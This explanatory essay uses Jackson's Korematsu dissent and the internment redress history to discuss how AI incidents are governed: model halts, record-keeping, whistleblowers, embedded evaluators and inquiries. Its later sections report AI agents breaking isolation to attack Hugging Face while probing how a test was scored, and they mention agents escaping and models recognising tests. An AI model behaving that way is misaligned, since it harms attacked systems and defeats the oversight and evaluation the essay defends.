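Jackson's main worry was precedent. A military order usually ends with the emergency, and the next commander can revoke it sooner. But once the Supreme Court has declared such an order constitutional, the principle "lies about like a loaded weapon" for any authority that can plausibly claim an urgent need. Jackson had seen this happen. In 1943 he and his colleagues unanimously upheld a night-time curfew on Japanese Americans in *Hirabayashi v. United States*, and the chief justice stressed that they were ruling only on the curfew. Eighteen months later the majority relied on that ruling to uphold removing people from their homes.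 *Korematsu, Hirabayashi, and the Second Monster* argues that the curfew case supplied the legal basis for the later one and has largely escaped notice.

Jackson doubted that judges could restrain the Army, and wrote that the main restraint on commanders must be their responsibility to "the political judgments of their contemporaries and to the moral judgments of history".

### Could the courts have done more?

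Jackson's dissent drew criticism from both sides. Justice Felix Frankfurter, who voted with the majority, replied that if an order is a proper way to fight a war, the Constitution allows it. According to Barrett (2005) in *A Commander's Power, a Civilian's Reason*, the law professor Eugene Rostow, who thought the Court should have protected Korematsu, called the dissent an "essay in nihilism". Jackson wanted to leave the Army free to act without creating a precedent, but Tribe and Gudridge (2004) point out in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution* that he never worked out how to achieve both.

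Justice Jackson's approach would have left most victims without a remedy. Korematsu would have escaped his criminal conviction, but soldiers could still have taken him to a camp. People who had obeyed the order had no conviction for a court to reverse. The law professor Stephen Vladeck (2010) reports in *Justice Jackson, the Memory of Internment, and the Rule of Law* that Jackson himself conceded in 1951 that his view came close to suspending habeas corpus, the right to have a court review one's detention.

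Critics can also say that Jackson invited officials to ignore the courts. He feared that they would do so anyway, having watched President Roosevelt, as a member of his administration in 1935, prepare to defy the Supreme Court if it ruled against him over leaving the gold standard. Even so, a general who knows in advance that judges will not intervene has one less reason to obey the law.

The reply is that refusing to approve an illegal act at least keeps it from becoming law. Vladeck (2025), in *Bonus 197*, compares such an act to running a red light while driving a relative to hospital. A judge might reduce the fine, but should not rule that the driver obeyed the law. This is a good argument against what the majority did, but it does not show that judges had to stop at refusing approval.

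Justice Frank Murphy's dissent suggests that they could have gone further. Murphy had no access to military secrets, but he noticed that nearly four months had passed between Pearl Harbor and the first exclusion order, and almost eleven before the Army removed the last person. That left time for individual hearings. British tribunals had examined about 74,000 German and Austrian residents in six months and interned only 2,000. A judge could also see without military training that DeWitt's reasoning was flawed. DeWitt had treated the absence of sabotage as a "disturbing and confirming indication" that sabotage was coming, so nothing Japanese Americans did could have shown that they were harmless.

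On the same day, in *Ex parte Endo*, the Court ruled unanimously that the government could not keep a citizen in a camp once it admitted that she was loyal. The judges found that no statute or presidential order authorised her detention, and they did not assess the military danger. Courts could therefore check whether an official had the power he claimed, and whether his stated reasons made sense, without being military experts.

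### Did voters restrain the government?

Jackson's first alternative to the courts, the political judgement of contemporaries, seems to have made things worse. Congress later set up the Commission on Wartime Relocation and Internment of Civilians to investigate, and its report, *Personal Justice Denied*, describes how the exclusion ended. By the spring of 1943 the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, and his senior colleagues had concluded that nothing justified keeping loyal citizens away from the West Coast, but they did not tell the public. Stimson raised the matter with Roosevelt and the cabinet in May 1944, but the president did nothing until after the November election.

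The commission found that politics caused the delay, which kept most people in the camps confined for about another year and a half. Politicians on the West Coast had strongly opposed letting them return. Elections were a poor restraint on the government here, because the victims were unpopular and officials had kept their own conclusions secret.

### What did later judgement achieve?

Legal scholars criticised the ruling within months, but the victims had to wait much longer for the government to accept that it had done wrong.

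| Year | What happened | What the people affected received |
|---|---|---|
| 1948 | Congress allowed claims for lost property | $37 million of the $148 million claimed, without an admission of wrongdoing |
| 1971 | Congress banned the detention of citizens unless an Act of Congress authorises it | Legal protection against a repeat |
| 1976 | President Gerald Ford declared that the removal had been wrong | An acknowledgement, but no formal apology |
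| 1983 | The commission found that there had been no military necessity | An official record of what happened |
| 1983–87 | Courts overturned the convictions of Korematsu and two other men | Cleared names |
| 1988 | Congress adopted the commission's main recommendations | An apology and $20,000 for each survivor |
| 2018 | The Supreme Court repudiated *Korematsu* | Nothing directly |

The commission heard more than 750 witnesses over 20 days of hearings. It blamed race prejudice, war hysteria and "a failure of political leadership" (quoted in Kutay, 2021).

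The breakthrough for Korematsu came in 1981, when Aiko Herzig-Yoshinaga, a researcher for the commission, and the legal historian Peter Irons found three kinds of evidence in government files:

- An original version of DeWitt's report showed that the Army had had time to review people individually and had simply expected the reviews to achieve little. The version the government gave the Court stressed how difficult such screening would be.
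- Intelligence memos had played down the threat of sabotage and spying, and the Justice Department had them long before it filed its arguments.
- A draft of the government's brief had warned the Court that parts of DeWitt's report were doubtful. The War Department got the warning watered down before the Justice Department filed the brief.

Korematsu asked the federal court in San Francisco to overturn his conviction because of this misconduct. The government agreed that the conviction should be overturned but did not want the court to make any findings about the 1940s. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel (1984), in *Court Reverses Korematsu Conviction*, refused to handle the case in such a "perfunctory" way and examined the evidence herself. At the hearing in November 1983, Korematsu said he wanted the government to admit it was wrong, according to Jerry Kang's *Internment, Redress, and Denial* (2004).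 Patel granted his petition that day and published her reasons the following April. The teaching website Immigration History reproduces her conclusion that the old ruling now stands as "a constant caution" in times of war.

Patel's insistence on examining the evidence was valuable because a quick dismissal would have helped one man but taught the public very little. An Oregon court, by contrast, vacated the conviction of another man, Minoru Yasui, at the government's request and without any real investigation.

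Kang thinks the cases of the 1980s placed too little blame on the Supreme Court. Attributing the problem to the government's hiding of evidence suggests that the judges would otherwise have decided correctly. Murphy's dissent supports Kang, because Murphy had found the main weaknesses in the public version of the report.

Later judgement also did not reach everyone responsible. Justice William Douglas, who had voted with the majority, wrote in his memoirs that the case was always on his conscience. Justice Hugo Black, who wrote the majority opinion, still said shortly before his death that the president and the Court had been right, according to Reason's *What the Japanese Internment Case Teaches About Judicial Deference to Presidential Power* (2025). No official was held personally liable, although the former assistant secretary of war, John McCloy, lived long enough to testify to the commission.

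### Did anyone use the "loaded weapon"?

The commission wrote that courts had never followed the wartime cases on race, and that *Korematsu* was "overruled in the court of history". Jackson's fear looks exaggerated in that respect. Vladeck also argues that the memory of the camps helped to prevent mass detention without individual suspicion inside the United States after 11 September 2001. That is plausible but hard to prove, since the 1971 law may partly explain why it did not happen. The government did, however, detain hundreds of Muslim men under immigration and witness laws.

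The other half of the ruling, deference to officials who say there is a danger, has lasted better. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Supreme Court upheld President Trump's restrictions on entry from several mostly Muslim countries. Chief Justice John Roberts also rejected *Korematsu*, quoting the commission's phrase and Jackson's words, "no place in law under the Constitution". In 2018 the American politics and law blog Lawyers, Guns & Money carried the objection that the Court had condemned the camps but not the reasoning that led to them. *Masquerading Behind a Facade of National Security* says the Court repeated the "extreme judicial deference" of 1944.

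The criticism is partly fair, but American courts had long deferred to the government about which foreigners may enter the country, so the majority did not need *Korematsu* to reach its result. Jackson seems to have been right that judges who accept one untested claim of danger make it easier to accept another, but one later case is not enough to tell how much the 1944 ruling contributed.

### Does the argument carry over to AI?

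Jackson, Barrett and Vladeck were writing about war powers and did not make the comparison with AI themselves. The comparison works best when a government restricts a model for security reasons it will not disclose.

The Commerce Department's order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted 18 days, and no court approved it. The D.C. Circuit's September 2026 ruling on the Pentagon's supply-chain label could matter for much longer. If the ruling survives Anthropic's request for a rehearing, any later administration could use its broad reading of "manipulate" against a software supplier whose terms it disliked. Jackson drew the same distinction between a commander's passing "incident" and a judicial doctrine.

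He may have underestimated how much an order can change behaviour without a judge's approval. A developer that expects a letter like the one about Fable 5 may give in before the government sends it, and then no court will review the demand.

Jackson's worry about official approval also applies when an authority lets a model stay on sale. If a judge refuses to halt a model because the state has not proved that it is dangerous, the judge should say exactly that and not call the model safe. Otherwise the developer could quote the ruling in its advertising, and another company could later cite it to defend a more capable model.

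The comparison is much weaker for developers' conduct. Jackson thought judges were nearly powerless because the Army had force, secrets and a war to win. OpenAI has none of the Army's power to resist a court order to hand over its logs.

Jackson could also rely on a principle against punishing people for their ancestry, which applied however great the danger was. There is no comparable principle for deciding whether a frontier model should be on sale. And Korematsu lost his home and his freedom, whereas Anthropic lost some weeks of sales.

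METR warned that a successor to GPT-5.6 Sol with a cleaner record might be more worrying. Taken too far, this warning has the same flaw as DeWitt's argument about sabotage, since the model would look dangerous whatever it did. METR's version is more defensible because models can recognise tests, and because METR said that deep access to the developer's systems could help settle the question. A regulator who distrusts a model's good behaviour should likewise say in advance what evidence would clear the model.

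### What would later investigators need?

Korematsu won his case partly because one copy of DeWitt's original report survived. The Army had burned others. An investigator looking into an AI incident would need at least the following records:

- the exact version of the model, including its weights
- the instructions and tools it had
- the messages it wrote, including its chain of thought
- the alerts that monitoring systems raised, and who saw them
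- the decisions managers made before and after the incident

With the model and its test environment, investigators could put the model in the same situation hundreds of times and count how often it misbehaved. They could also remove one instruction and see whether the result changed. Historians of the war cannot run experiments like these. A developer that deletes an old model's weights makes such experiments impossible, even if it keeps every email.

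The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to keep records of serious incidents for at least five years. That is long enough for most investigations by a regulator, but the papers used to clear Korematsu were almost forty years old by then. Courts can also order companies to keep evidence for a lawsuit, as a federal magistrate judge did in May 2025 when she told OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI objected that this invaded its users' privacy. That objection is much weaker for the logs of an agent in an internal test, which should contain few customer conversations, if any.

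Records are useful only if outsiders know to ask for them. The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*). If the figures in California's lawsuit are right, the public had heard about only a minority of OpenAI's losses of control. Some reports have to stay confidential at first because they describe flaws that attackers could use. A law could require the regulator to publish them after a fixed period, such as five years, unless it can still give a specific reason for secrecy.

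Staff can also reveal what a company leaves out of its reports. In 1944 Justice Department lawyers knew that DeWitt's report was unreliable but did not tell the judges. California's SB 53 now protects some employees of AI companies who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. It also makes large developers provide an anonymous channel for such reports. But the protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who saw an agent escape would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report suspected illegality. California could easily extend the protection to everyone who works on a frontier model, including contractors.

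### How good are the investigations so far?

METR published its report on the Hugging Face attack in August 2026, about six weeks after the attack. It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

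The investigators reached such a detailed conclusion so quickly because the agents had left a written record of their plans, which people who break into computers rarely do. But the reasons a model writes down may not be what produced its behaviour, so changing the scoring and rerunning the test would show more about the cause than reading the messages.

The investigators also had only six days and depended on OpenAI's consent for access. METR's report concentrated on the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, not on whether OpenAI's managers ignored warnings. Answering that question requires the managers' emails and testimony.

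Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered a partial solution in September. Constantin describes Amodei's plan for "embedded evaluators", outside teams with desks, badges and company laptops inside Anthropic. They would have almost the same access as the company's own risk staff and would be free to publish what they find. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the commitment.

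An embedded evaluator could notice a missed alert the week it happened, while a visiting investigator might hear about it months later or never. The evaluator would also know which records exist, so the company would find it harder to lose them. However, evaluators who share an office with a company's staff for a year may become reluctant to embarrass them. A company can also withdraw a voluntary promise when it becomes inconvenient. The most important details are who picks the evaluators, who can dismiss them, and whether the company's lawyers can delay what they publish. METR's experience with OpenAI's approval process suggests that the contract should guarantee evaluators the freedom to publish.

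Anthropic went further in late November, when Amodei announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the early training of its next model from November to January, according to Scripps News. He called the delay a precaution, not a response to a particular problem. Barrett writes that Jackson believed powerful people could restrain themselves, and this is an example of a company doing so at some cost. But Amodei also called for mandatory outside testing, and for risk assessments that cover models used only inside the company, so he evidently does not think voluntary restraint is enough.

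### Can legislatures do better?

Unlike METR, a congressional committee can demand documents and question executives under oath. According to Lau and colleagues, the incoming Democratic majorities plan to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. When somebody suggested televised trials of technology executives, Senator Ed Markey joked that the subpoenas would require new forests for paper. An inquiry could go wrong by becoming that kind of trial.

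It is not yet clear who in Congress would lead the work. Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become Speaker of the House, had not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdiction. Members of both parties have also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House, which plans to use its members' contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to assess the cause of an incident and advise Congress. The caucus may be able to give advice quickly, but it is an informal group that cannot issue subpoenas, so it would again depend on what companies chose to tell it.

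The internment commission is a better model for a major incident. Congress gave it clear questions, and it heard victims and former officials as well as historians. It also searched the government's files, where one of its researchers found the evidence that cleared Korematsu. A commission on the Hugging Face attack would need a similar mandate and engineers who could rerun the models. It should also hear from the people whose systems the agents attacked, because OpenAI's logs may not show all the damage.

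Congress took nearly forty years to set up the internment commission. An AI commission should start while the staff involved still remember what happened and before the developer retires the models. It could work alongside California's lawsuit if it agreed with the court on how to handle confidential evidence.

### What if the harm is permanent?

Later judgement cannot undo serious harm. Many of the Japanese Americans the US government confined during the Second World War had died before Congress agreed in 1988 to pay survivors $20,000 each, and the money could not restore the years survivors had spent in camps. If an AI model helped somebody start a deadly epidemic, an inquiry could find out who was to blame but could not bring back the dead, and in the worst case there might be no survivors to hold an inquiry.

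The prospect of judgement may prevent some harm, but only if the people making the decision expect to suffer for it. The officials behind the internment had little to fear, since none of them faced personal liability. An AI company may face lawsuits within months, and investors can also sue Anthropic, which listed its shares in November, if it misleads them about safety. But the threat of damages is weaker when a disaster would cost more than everything the company owns, or when its executives believe that a rival will take the same risk if they do not.

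Later review can correct mistaken halts better than mistaken releases. If officials wrongly stop a model for a month, a court can lift the order and a legislature can compensate the developer, but nobody can undo mass deaths caused by a release that officials wrongly allowed. This adds to the case for short halts on incomplete evidence when the possible harm is permanent, provided officials keep the evidence for others to check.

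Investigations can also be fast enough to prevent the next incident. Developers now replace their leading models within months, so an inquiry that takes two years will mostly describe models that nobody uses any more, while one that reports within weeks can still influence the next release. Anthropic now plans to wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model for research on future ones. Embedded evaluators could use that time to test the model for problems revealed by earlier incidents, and Anthropic should let them extend the wait if they find any.
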